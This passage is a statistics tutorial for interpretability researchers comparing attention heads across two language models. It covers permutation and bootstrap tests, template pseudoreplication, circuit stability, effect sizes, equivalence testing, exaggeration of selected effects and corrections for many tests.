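4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $m$ times, and count the $b$ repetitions that equal or exceed the value from step 1.
5. Report $p = (b+1)/(m+1)$.

The added ones include the observed arrangement in the count, since it is one of the possible arrangements. They also prevent a p-value of exactly zero, which no finite number of random flips could justify.

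The smallest p-value that $m$ flips allow is therefore $1/(m+1)$, or 0.01 for 99 flips, 0.001 for 999 and 0.00001 for 99,999. With 999 flips, the researcher could only report 0.001 for her largest head, although the t-test gave 0.00003. Adding flips takes little compute, because they reuse the stored differences instead of running the models again. The number of prompts also limits the p-value. With $n$ prompts, there are only $2^n$ ways to assign signs, and the observed arrangement and its mirror image give the same absolute mean, so the smallest two-sided p-value is $2/2^n$. This is negligible for 200 prompts, but it is 0.0625 for five, so five prompts can never give a two-sided p-value of 0.05 or less.

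The sign-flip test doesn't need the differences to be normally distributed, but it does need the prompts to be independent and the differences to be symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. Suppose A is slightly below B on most prompts and far above it on a few, so that the average difference is zero. A small p-value would then be correct evidence that the models differ at this head, but misleading evidence about the average difference. With many prompts and no extreme outliers, the two tests usually agree.

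### Bootstrap intervals

A p-value doesn't give the range of differences that are compatible with the data. The bootstrap estimates this range by treating the sample as a stand-in for the population:

1. Draw $n$ prompts from the sample at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Compute the mean of their differences.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the means.
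4. Report the values that cut off the lowest and the highest 2.5 per cent.

When she draws a prompt, she has to take its values from both models to keep the benefit of pairing. For the largest head, the interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.44 standard deviations. With a p-value of 0.00003, there is little doubt that the difference exists, but the upper end of the interval is nearly three times the lower end, so its size is still uncertain.

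The bootstrap requires independent prompts and enough of them to represent the population, since it can't draw a kind of prompt that the sample doesn't contain. It doesn't require a symmetric or normal distribution. With few prompts, the interval from the simple version above is too narrow. With ten, it is about 18 per cent narrower than the corresponding t interval.

### Tokens and templates

All these methods rely on independent samples. Counting measurements that depend on one another as if they were independent is called pseudoreplication.

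If the researcher copied each of her 200 prompts 50 times and tested all 10,000 differences, $t$ would rise from 4.2 to 30 without any new information. Treating the 50 tokens of each prompt as 50 samples is a milder form of the same mistake, because tokens of one text share a topic, a style and most of their context, and each token's activations depend on the tokens before it. Unless the question is about variation within texts, she should average over each text's tokens and test one value per text.

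Templates are a less obvious case. Researchers often produce prompts by filling in a sentence such as "Then [name] and [name] went to the [place]" with different words. Suppose the 200 prompts come from 10 templates with 20 prompts each. For prompt $k$ from template $j$, we can write

$$d_{jk} = \mu + u_j + e_{jk},$$

where $\mu$ is the average difference over all templates of this kind, $u_j$ is what template $j$ adds to it, and $e_{jk}$ is what remains. The intra-class correlation $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that lies between templates:

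$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

With $m$ prompts per template, the true variance of $\bar d$ is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

For $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7$. The 200 prompts contain as much information about the average as $200/6.7 \approx 30$ independent ones, so the head at 0.30 has a $t$ of $0.30 \times \sqrt{30} \approx 1.6$ instead of 4.2. With ten templates, there are nine degrees of freedom and the p-value is about 0.14, so her strongest result would not pass even an uncorrected test.

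More prompts from the same templates would hardly help:

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Effective sample | $t$ for the head at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 30 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 33 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 91 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 4.2 |

The relevant correlation is that of the differences between the models, so a template that raises a head's value equally in both does no harm. This correlation can vary between heads. If it were 0.3 everywhere, a naive test at 0.05 would flag about 45 per cent of the heads at which nothing differs, or about 350 of the 784. The researcher found 60, so most of her heads probably depend much less on the template. However, any particular head near the top of the list may still be there because it depends strongly on the template.

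This analysis assumes that she wants to generalise to new templates. If her claim is only about these ten, the variation between them is no longer sampling error. The standard error then includes only the variation within templates, and $t$ rises from 1.6 to about 5.1. Most claims about what a head does are meant to apply to new templates, since few readers care about ten particular ones.

### Testing by template

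The simplest remedy is to average the 20 differences within each template and run a paired t-test on the ten averages. In the example, taking the total variance as 1, each average has a variance of $0.3 + 0.7/20 = 0.335$, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.335/10} = 0.18$ and $t$ is again 1.6.

The permutation test and the bootstrap need only a small change. In the sign-flip test, she flips all 20 differences of a template together. This leaves $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.002, no matter how large the difference is or how many flips she runs. This is a serious restriction because she will later have to correct for 784 heads. Using 15 templates would lower this minimum to about 0.00006. In the bootstrap, she draws ten templates with replacement and keeps all the prompts of each one. The sample size is now ten, so the bootstrap interval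 tends to be too narrow, as it does with any ten values.

Clustered standard errors serve the same purpose within a formula. With $J$ templates,

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{cl}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{J}{J-1}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(\sum_{k}(d_{jk}-\bar d)\Big)^{2}}.$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each template, then squares the sum. If the deviations are independent, they mostly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they all have the same sign, their sum is large, which makes the standard error larger. When all templates have the same number of prompts, the result equals the standard error computed from the ten template averages. With few templates, this standard error can be too small, and using a $t$ distribution with $J-1$ degrees of freedom only partly corrects for that.

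A mixed-effects model fits the equation for $d_{jk}$ and estimates $\mu$, $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_e$ together. For a design as simple as this one, it offers little beyond the t-test on averages. It becomes useful when templates have very different numbers of prompts, or when prompts depend on one another in more than one way. For example, if the researcher puts the same 20 names into all ten templates, prompts with the same name are also related, and she can add a second term for names. She has to assume a distribution for each term, usually a normal one, and ten templates are too few to check that assumption.

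### How much the selected components change with the prompts

Researchers often then select the components with the largest average effects, but this selection can be much less stable than the averages. Méloux and colleagues measured the stability of selected circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, on three simple tasks such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, ran a gradient-based search for a circuit on each, and compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. For example, two circuits of 20 connections each that share 15 score $15/25 = 0.6$. They also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts.

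| Average Jaccard index | Bootstrap samples | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Only the five model–task pairs tested in all three ways | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

I don't trust this comparison as evidence that rewording matters less than resampling, because something besides the choice of prompts must have changed. A bootstrap sample is supposed to imitate a new dataset of the same size, so the first two columns should be similar. The circuits also differed greatly in quality. On one task, the bootstrap circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66 per cent of prompts, compared with 15 or 16 per cent for the other two methods.

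The bootstrap results are still a useful warning for comparisons of two models. On a task about completing a range of years, two circuits found in the same model overlapped by 0.42 on average in the base Llama and 0.33 in the instruction-tuned one. If a researcher found one circuit in each model and they overlapped by 0.35, that would not by itself show that tuning had changed anything, because two searches of the same model could give the same overlap.

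The selection of connections for a circuit can vary between samples even when their effects are measured precisely. If the standard deviation of a connection's effect is half its mean, the standard error over 200 prompts is only 3.5 per cent of the mean. But if the cut-off is 0.100, two connections with true effects of 0.101 and 0.099 and a standard error of 0.010 will each be in the circuit in roughly half of all samples. Méloux and colleagues mention such borderline connections as one possible explanation for part of their results. Reporting each component's average with an interval avoids the problem because it doesn't require a cut-off.

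The circuit found also depends on the analyst's choices. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for one task in GPT-2 small while varying several settings. Of 32,491 possible connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, and only 7 appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one of their eight bootstrap results meets this standard. That result is an average Jaccard index of 1.00 for GPT-2 small on verb agreement, where the search with its usual settings returned a single connection.

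*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) requires a component to be stable before selecting it. The method deletes each prompt with probability $p$, runs a circuit search of the user's choice on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component in the circuit if the search selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, excludes it if the search omits it in more than a share $\tau$, and otherwise abstains.

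This rule comes with a guarantee. Suppose that someone adds, removes or replaces $r$ prompts. A run deletes all the affected prompts with probability $p^r$, and in that case the change has no effect. The share of runs that select a component can therefore fall by at most $1 - p^r$. If it was above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $p^r \geq 1.5 - \tau$, so the largest permitted number of changes is

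$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

For $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.99$, this gives 59 changes. The argument shows only that most runs would still select the component. The share could be below 95 per cent, so a new analysis of the changed prompts might abstain.

In the tests on GPT-2 small, the guarantees covered between 8 and 59 changes to datasets of 100 prompts. A guarantee of 42 would let the researcher replace two of her ten templates with any others, 40 prompts in all, which an ordinary bootstrap over prompts cannot guarantee. But it depends on discarding almost all the data in every run. With $p = 0.99$, a run keeps one prompt out of 100 on average, and would keep none in 37 per cent of cases. The method therefore selects connections that stand out on nearly any single prompt and tends to miss those that matter only on average. Even so, on new prompts of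 the same kind, the certified circuits for three tasks matched the accuracy of the ordinary ones with 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections.

The running time depends on the search method. On an image model, Anani and colleagues found that one ordinary search took 1.0 seconds and 1,000 repetitions took 1,007 seconds. They reduced the time for 1,000 repetitions to 2.4 seconds by storing each image's scores and recombining them instead of recomputing them. This should work for any search that averages scores over prompts, but not for one that removes components step by step, because each step depends on the earlier ones. Small datasets are harder to work around. With 50 images, the settings for the larger guarantees left between zero and three images per run, and accuracy fell.

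A researcher comparing A and B needs to test the difference in selection rates, because a separate certificate for each model isn't enough. The method could certify a head in A and abstain in B when the rates are 96 and 94 per cent.

### What one set of published tests covered

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied how three versions of OLMo 2 represent an instruction: the base model, a supervised fine-tune, and a further version trained on preferences. They ran each model on a question without its instruction, inserted the residual stream recorded at the end of the instruction into one or more layers, and measured how far the correct answer rose in the model's ranking of next tokens. They claim that patching two layers together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

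To test this, they took the ten layer combinations with the largest average effect for each model and task. For each of 100 prompts, they recorded a 1 if the joint effect was at least as large as the sum and a 0 otherwise, then ran a t-test on these values. The published p-values are all below $10^{-198}$.

These p-values don't support the claim. To show that the inequality usually holds, the test should compare the average of the ones and zeros with 0.5. The published $t$ statistics fit a comparison with 50, as if someone had mistaken a proportion for a count. Such a test gives $t = -985$ if the inequality holds on exactly 50 of 100 prompts, and $t = -4{,}999$ if it holds on one. Both values appear in the published tables. For layers 3 and 7 on a task about which animals can fly, a pair highlighted in the text, the $t$ and p-value for the supervised fine-tune correspond to only 39 of 100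 prompts. Many other pairs correspond to 80 or more, but "at least as large" also includes ties. In the same model, on a task about opposites, layers 0 and 15 together achieved 0.13, the same as layer 0 alone, and the published p-value for this pair is zero.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues recorded how often each attention head was on a path that gave the correct answer a high rank. They report bootstrap intervals from 10,000 resamples and, separately, p-values from a t-test against noise. Most heads were significant, but this is hard to interpret because a frequency can't be negative, so any head that is active on a fair share of prompts will differ from zero. The p-values in the published grids are not corrected for the number of heads, and I found no sign of a correction for the layer combinations either.

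The 100 prompts for each task contained different questions but used the same instruction. In one task, for example, a different adjective followed the instruction "Given an adjective, state its antonym" each time. The study used the 200 rewordings of each instruction only in a separate analysis of how the representations cluster. Variation between wordings matters in a study of how models represent instructions, but no formula for the standard error can estimate it from one wording per task.

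## Effect sizes in standard-deviation units

The head at the top of the researcher's list differs between A and B by 0.30 standard deviations. To judge whether that is a large difference, she needs to know which standard deviation she divided by and how a difference of that size affects the model's answers. She can't judge it from the p-value of 0.00003, because more prompts would have made the p-value even smaller.

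### Cohen's d, its paired form and Hedges' g

The best-known standardised effect size is Cohen's $d$, after the psychologist Jacob Cohen. For two separate groups of equal size, with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ and standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$, it is

$$d_s = \frac{\bar a - \bar b}{\sqrt{(s_A^2 + s_B^2)/2}}.$$

Paired data allow another version, the mean difference over the standard deviation of the differences:

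$$d_z = \frac{\bar d}{s_d} = \frac{t}{\sqrt n}.$$

This is the researcher's 0.30. The two denominators are related by $s_d^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2c\,s_A s_B$, where $c$ is again the correlation between the two models' values on the same prompt. If both models have the same spread,

$$d_z = \frac{d_s}{\sqrt{2(1-c)}}.$$

The two agree at $c = 0.5$. At $c = 0.9$, which is plausible for two fine-tunes of one base model, $d_z$ is 2.2 times as large.

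*Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) gives an example with ten pairs of film ratings, in which the first film averages 8.7 and the second 7.7. If twenty different people gave the ratings, $d_s$ is 1.13, but if ten people each rated both films, the same numbers give a $d_z$ of 1.50. Some statisticians call $d_z$ an overestimate because pairing makes a difference easier to detect without making it any larger. Others consider the variation between people irrelevant to a paired question. Lakens generally recommends dividing by the average of the two standard deviations, a version called $d_{av}$, because readers can work out $d_z$ themselves from $t$ and $n$. *Is "sky" bluer than "grass" is green?*, a study of word and colour associations, reports both versions where it can. A comparison of attention heads could easily do the same.

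All these versions come out slightly too large in small samples. Hedges' $g$ corrects for this with a factor that depends on the degrees of freedom:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4\,\mathrm{df} - 1}\right) d.$$

With 200 prompts, the correction is 0.4 per cent and hardly worth making. With ten template averages, it is 8.6 per cent.

### The same difference over five standard deviations

Suppose the researcher measured her heads by direct logit attribution, and the top head's contribution to the correct answer averages 0.030 logits more in A than in B. She could divide this difference by any of the following standard deviations. The third row uses the ten templates and the intra-class correlation of 0.3 from the earlier example, and the last row assumes that she has retrained both models several times with new random seeds.

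| Standard deviation of | In logits | The difference of 0.030 in these units |
|---|---|---|
| the 200 differences between A and B | 0.100 | 0.30 |
| the head's 200 values in one model ($c = 0.9$) | 0.224 | 0.13 |
| the ten template averages of the difference | 0.058 | 0.52 |
| the average differences of all 784 heads | 0.008 | 3.8 |
| this head's average difference over repeated training | 0.060 | 0.50 |

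"A difference of 0.3 sigma" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which standard deviation is the denominator. The first row shows how consistent the difference is from prompt to prompt, and the second compares it with the head's ordinary variation between prompts. In the last row, retraining the models typically shifts the head's difference by twice its observed size, so another pair of models could easily have shown no difference, or one in the opposite direction.

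The third row is easy to misread. Averaging within templates removes some of the variation, so the effect size rises from 0.30 to 0.52 even though the evidence gets weaker ($t$ falls from 4.2 to 1.6). A researcher who correctly tests by template and reports the resulting $d_z$ will appear to have found a larger effect than one who ignored the templates.

The fourth row gives the most impressive number, but it depends on how many prompts she ran. If the other heads vary between prompts about as much as this one, sampling noise alone gives their averages a standard deviation of $0.100/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.007$ logits, which is most of the 0.008. With 10,000 prompts, the noise would shrink and the spread over heads would fall to roughly 0.0036. The same 0.030 logits would then be more than eight standard deviations from the average head. This kind of score can help rank heads within one study,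 but it isn't a stable measure of effect size.

### Why almost every head differs

A head's average difference would be zero only if the positive and negative differences on individual prompts cancelled exactly, and nothing in training pushes them to cancel.

If the adapters start at layer 10, the heads in layers 1 to 9 have the same weights and inputs in both models, so their differences are zero on every prompt. A researcher can tell this from the training configuration without running a test. For every other component, the null hypothesis of no difference is almost certainly false, and a test with a large enough sample will reject it.

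In units of $d_z$, the uncorrected cut-off is about $1.96/\sqrt n$. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate of 0.05 by 784, raises it to about $4.0/\sqrt n$. The table below also shows how many heads would pass if their true differences followed a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.035. With 200 prompts, about 62 would pass the uncorrected cut-off, close to the 60 she has.

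| Prompts | Uncorrected cut-off | Heads expected to pass | Corrected cut-off | Heads expected to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.14 | 62 | 0.28 | fewer than 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 148 | 0.13 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 463 | 0.04 | 213 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 674 | 0.013 | 564 |

Only about three of these 784 heads have a true difference larger than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. With 10,000 prompts, 213 heads pass the corrected test, and nearly all of them differ by less than that. The correction guards against false positives, so it can't remove these differences, which are real but mostly too small to matter. With more prompts, more heads like these will pass.

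### Why "small", "medium" and "large" don't transfer

Cohen suggested calling a $d$ of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens calls these values arbitrary and accepts them only when a finding is so new that there is nothing to compare it with. He points out that an intervention with a $d$ of 0.1 would matter a great deal if it reliably reduced suicides.

Cohen's labels assume something like the variation between people, which has no equivalent for a head in a language model, although comparisons of heads are arguably new enough to qualify for the labels. A head's standard deviation depends on which prompts the researcher wrote. If she varies only the names in one sentence, the differences will probably be similar on every prompt, making $s_d$ small and $d_z$ large. With more varied prompts, the same head will have a lower $d_z$. Pairing also affects which label applies. At $c = 0.9$,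 a "small" effect of 0.2 between separate groups becomes a $d_z$ of 0.45, which is almost "medium".

Two invented heads show how misleading $d_z$ can be. The first adds an average of 0.001 logits more in A than in B, with a standard deviation of 0.0005. Its $d_z$ is 2, which is very large by Cohen's standard, but the difference will almost never change an answer. The second behaves identically in both models on 95 per cent of prompts and adds 4 logits more in A on the other 5 per cent. Its average difference is 0.20 logits with a standard deviation of 0.87, so its $d_z$ is only 0.23, which is small by Cohen's standard, but the head could be deciding the answer on those 5 per cent of prompts.

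Lakens prefers instead to compare an effect with others in the literature, which works only if the effects are divided by the same kind of standard deviation. For example, Bayram reports gaps of about half a standard deviation between retrieval heads and other heads, but that standard deviation is taken across heads, so the researcher can't compare her 0.30 with those gaps.

### The share of the behavioural gap

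The natural comparison for a head's effect is the difference in behaviour it is supposed to explain. Suppose A prefers the correct answer by an average of 1.5 logits more than B does. The top head's effect of 0.030 logits is then 2 per cent of that difference. This percentage doesn't depend on the spread over prompts or heads, and a reader can understand it without knowing any statistics.

Direct attribution misses indirect effects, so a better estimate is the share of the gap that closes when she patches the head's output from A into B. She should divide the average change by the average gap, because the ratio on a single prompt can become very large when the two models nearly agree. She also can't add up the shares of different heads, because in Prakash and colleagues' study the shares of two groups added up to more than the whole gap.

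### The smallest difference of interest

After choosing the unit, she still needs to decide, before seeing the results, how large a difference has to be to matter. Statisticians call this threshold the smallest effect size of interest. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a clinical example. Patients with lower back pain mark its intensity on a line 100 millimetres long, and they report feeling "slightly better" instead of "equal" once the mark has moved 9 millimetres. A treatment that moves the mark by less may have a real effect that patients don't notice.

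Heads have no such obvious threshold, and researchers in other fields have found several ways to set one:

- *Validating genuine changes in heartbeat-evoked potentials using pseudotrials and surrogate procedures* took the lowest end of the confidence intervals in an earlier meta-analysis, a Hedges' $g$ of 0.19.
- *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication in brain stimulation, used the effect that the original study had only a 33 per cent chance of detecting. For a study of a head with 100 prompts and no correction, that would be a $d_z$ of about 0.15. If a replication rules out anything larger, the first study was lucky to find its result, whether or not the effect exists.
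- *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* found no substantive basis for a threshold and fell back on a $d$ of 0.10.

A fallback like the last one would bring back the denominator problem. A fixed share of the behavioural gap seems better for attention heads, though the exact percentage is a matter of judgement.

### Testing for the absence of a difference

Researchers comparing two models often conclude from a p-value above 0.05 that a head did *not* change. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes this as a common mistake.

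No test can establish that a difference is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can establish that it is smaller than a chosen bound $\Delta$. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, with the statistics

$$t_L = \frac{\bar d + \Delta}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad t_U = \frac{\bar d - \Delta}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

We use $t_L$ to test whether the difference is above $-\Delta$ and $t_U$ to test whether it is below $\Delta$. Both tests pass at the 5 per cent level if $t_L$ is above 1.65 and $t_U$ is below −1.65. This is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

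Suppose the researcher decided in advance to ignore anything under 5 per cent of the gap, or 0.075 logits. Treating the 200 prompts as independent, her top head has a 90 per cent interval from 0.018 to 0.042 logits. It therefore passes the equivalence test, even though it differs from zero with a p-value of 0.00003. The two results are compatible, and *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a study of how repetition affects belief in opinions, describes results of this kind as simply too small to care about. If she had set the bound at 1 per cent of the gap, or 0.015 logits, the whole interval would lie above it and the head would count as meaningfully different. A researcher who chose the bound after seeing the interval could therefore reach either conclusion.

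Equivalence tests need a lot of data when the bound is tight. With 200 prompts, the interval extends 0.012 logits on either side of the estimate, so she could not demonstrate equivalence within 0.010 logits even for a head with an observed difference of zero. She would need about 860 prompts for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it, and more if the prompts share templates. Treating dependent prompts as independent is a problem here too, because it makes the interval too narrow and a false finding of equivalence more likely.

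A bound on each head's effect also doesn't bound their combined effect. If each of the 784 heads added 0.002 logits more in A, each difference would be far below the bound, but together they would sum to 1.57 logits, the whole gap.

### How selection exaggerates effects

Heads that pass a significance test tend to look more different than they are. With 200 prompts, the corrected cut-off is 0.28 standard deviations, so every head that passes has an observed difference of at least 0.28, whatever its true difference. A head with a true difference of 0.15 can pass only if the sample overstates that difference.

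Gelman and Carlin (2014, *Beyond Power Calculations*) call this a type M error, for magnitude. They measure it by the exaggeration ratio, the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. A type S error is a significant estimate with the wrong sign. Their calculation takes an assumed true effect, the standard error, the degrees of freedom and the significance threshold, so it is easy to use a threshold corrected for multiple comparisons.

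For a true difference of 0.15 and 200 prompts, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.071$. The true difference is 2.1 standard errors from zero, and the corrected cut-off is 4.0. To be significant, an estimate must therefore be at least 1.9 standard errors above the true difference, which happens about 3 per cent of the time. These significant estimates average 0.31, about twice the true value. A significant estimate with the wrong sign is practically impossible at this threshold.

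| Prompts | Chance of passing, uncorrected | Exaggeration | Chance of passing, corrected | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 56% | 1.3 | 3% | 2.1 |
| 500 | 92% | 1.05 | 26% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 1.00 | 77% | 1.1 |

The correction reduces the number of false positives but makes the surviving estimates less accurate. This loss of accuracy doesn't justify dropping the correction, but it is a reason to run more prompts and to avoid taking effect sizes from a list of significant heads.

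Weaker effects and noisier studies give much worse ratios. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 8 percentage points more often than the others, with a p-value of 0.015. The literature on sex ratios suggests that any true difference is well under one percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a survey of this size would overstate it eightfold on average and have a 19 per cent chance of having the wrong sign.

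The assumed true effect has to come from outside the estimate being checked. If the researcher entered her observed 0.30 as the truth, the calculation would reassure her that 0.30 is about right. Fresh prompts are the obvious remedy, since they played no part in selecting the head. Gelman and Carlin also mention hierarchical models, which here would use the other heads as evidence. If the true differences really had a standard deviation of 0.035, the best estimate for a head observed at 0.30 would be

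$$0.30 \times \frac{200 \times 0.035^2}{1 + 200 \times 0.035^2} \approx 0.06.$$

This is probably too pessimistic, because the formula assumes that the true differences are normally distributed. If a few heads differ far more than the rest, a head observed at 0.30 could well be one of them. Still, the gap between 0.06 and 0.30 shows how little we can conclude from the estimate alone.

In *more on my paper with john carlin*, Gelman (2016) says he wouldn't typically use these calculations, because he doesn't want to summarise results by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this, since Gelman's 2014 article with Carlin recommends them both before and after data collection. Gelman's preference is practical for grids of heads, because a researcher who publishes all 784 estimates with their intervals has no significance filter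 to correct for. Readers will still look at the largest estimates first, though, so the exaggeration returns as soon as somebody singles out a head.

### Did reinforcement learning change a few weights or all of them?

A dispute about model weights shows how much a result can depend on a threshold. Reinforcement learning trains a model towards answers that earn a high reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared published models before and after such training and concluded that it updates only 5 to 30 per cent of the weights. They counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by no more than 0.00001.

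Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, disputes the idea of a subnetwork. Verma counted a weight as changed if it had moved by more than 1 per cent of the standard deviation of the base weights in its matrix. No weight met this threshold in either a 32-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA or a 14-billion-parameter model with full fine-tuning. Verma concludes that the update consists of tiny, diffuse shifts, and that a subnetwork appears only with a lower threshold.

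The share of changed weights can be almost anything:

| Model | A weight counts as changed if | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7b-kto | it moved by more than 0.00000001 | 28% |
| Eurus-7b-kto | it moved by more than 0.00001 | 4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, one update | its 32-bit value differs | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, one update | its 16-bit value (BF16) differs | 0.6% |
| 14B model, full fine-tuning | it moved by more than 1% of the base standard deviation | 0% |

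The first two rows come from Mukherjee and colleagues. The two for Qwen3-30B-A3B come from *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which measured the same updates in several number formats. BF16 is a coarse format, and rounding discards any step that changes a weight $w$ by less than roughly $|w|/256$. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies the learning rate, which scales each step, as the main control on how sparse the updates look. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate in *The Path Not Taken*, the apparent sparsity largely vanished.

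Zhu and colleagues also object to a fixed tolerance such as 0.00001, because the gaps between neighbouring BF16 values grow with the size of the weight. Near 0.001, neighbouring values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a real change in the stored weight can count as no change. Using a tolerance proportional to the weight, they found that 36 to 92 per cent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 19 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. This better threshold changes the percentages a good deal, but reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning does.

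Verma's zero is weaker evidence for diffuse change than it seems. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the overall change to the MLP weights was about 0.001 of their overall size, so a typical weight moved by roughly 0.1 per cent of a standard deviation. The threshold was ten times higher, so hardly any weight would pass it if all of them had moved slightly. The result would be the same if a tenth of them had moved three times as far and the rest had not moved at all. The 99.5 per cent figure in 32-bit precision is better evidence for change almost everywhere.

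Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether their subnetwork could reproduce the behaviour of full training by repeating the training with all other weights frozen. The average score was slightly higher than after full training, at 41.9 against 40.3 per cent with one algorithm and 72.2 against 69.8 with another. This shows that the subnetwork was sufficient, but it probably doesn't show that other sets of weights would have done worse. Zhu and colleagues trained only weights chosen for their position and small magnitude in the original model, and their results also closely tracked full training.

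All the shifts in Verma's 14-billion-parameter model were tiny relative to the base weights' standard deviation. Its score on the AIME mathematics competition, measured with long reasoning before each answer, nevertheless fell from 0.458 to 0.222.

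## Correcting for hundreds of tests

The researcher's list has 60 heads with p-values below 0.05, and about 39 would be expected by chance. With 784 independent tests and no true differences, the probability of getting no false positives at that threshold is $0.95^{784}$, or about 3 in a billion billion.

Chance also produces a few fairly large differences. If all the true differences are zero, the largest of 784 averages over 200 independent prompts is typically around 0.23 standard deviations and the second largest around 0.22, the same size as her second-largest difference. The head with a difference of 0.30 is harder to attribute to chance, because noise alone produces a difference that large in only about 3 per cent of such grids.

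If the heads were independent, the number of false positives would rarely be more than 12 away from the expected 39, so 60 would be good evidence that some heads differ between the models. But the heads of one model influence each other, which makes the number of false positives much less predictable, so the surplus of 21 is weaker evidence.

### Bonferroni and Holm

A correction replaces the cut-off of 0.05 with a stricter one that depends on the number of tests. The simplest, named after the Italian mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive in the whole family of tests:

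1. Count the tests in the family, $m$.
2. Divide the permitted error rate $\alpha$ by $m$.
3. Declare a result significant if its p-value is at most $\alpha/m$.

Suppose $m_0$ of the $m$ null hypotheses are true. With a threshold of $\alpha/m$, each of these produces a false positive with a probability of at most $\alpha/m$. The probability of at least one false positive is no greater than the sum of these probabilities, which is at most $m_0\alpha/m$ and can't exceed $\alpha$ because $m_0 \le m$. The sum is an upper limit even when the tests depend on one another, so the guarantee holds for any form of dependence.

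For 784 heads and $\alpha = 0.05$, the cut-off is 0.000064. The head at 0.30 has a p-value of 0.000034 and passes. The head at 0.22 has a p-value of 0.0021, more than thirty times the cut-off, and fails. Some software multiplies the p-values by 784 instead of dividing $\alpha$ by 784, which gives 0.027 for the first head and 1 (the maximum) for the second.

Sture Holm published an improved version in 1979:

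1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, the next with $\alpha/(m-2)$, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its cut-off, and declare all the earlier ones significant.

The cut-off can rise without weakening the guarantee. When the procedure reaches its first true null hypothesis, it has passed only false ones, so at least $m_0$ hypotheses remain and the cut-off is at most $\alpha/m_0$. The probability that any of the $m_0$ true null hypotheses has a p-value that low is at most $\alpha$. Holm's procedure therefore rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni's rejects, and sometimes more, with the same upper limit on the error rate.

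The gain is large only when many results are significant. In the researcher's case, the cut-off for the head with a p-value of 0.22 is now $0.05/783$, which still rounds to 0.000064. The p-value is above this cut-off, so the procedure stops there.

Both corrections work only if the test can produce small enough p-values. A sign-flip test needs at least 15,679 flips to reach the cut-off. Flipping whole templates also requires at least 15 templates, and with exactly 15, a head can pass only if all 15 template averages have the same sign.

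### Benjamini and Hochberg

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a different target in 1995, the false discovery rate. This is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, counting the share as zero if there are none. Their procedure is:

1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(m)}$.
2. Find the largest rank $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \leq kq/m$, where $q$ is the permitted false discovery rate.
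3. Declare the results at ranks 1 to $k$ significant.

The formula is easier to understand when rearranged as $m\,p_{(k)}/k \leq q$. If the researcher put her cut-off at $p_{(k)}$, $k$ heads would pass, and she could expect up to $m\,p_{(k)}$ false positives. The ratio therefore estimates the share of false positives in her list, and the procedure selects the longest list for which this estimate is at most $q$.

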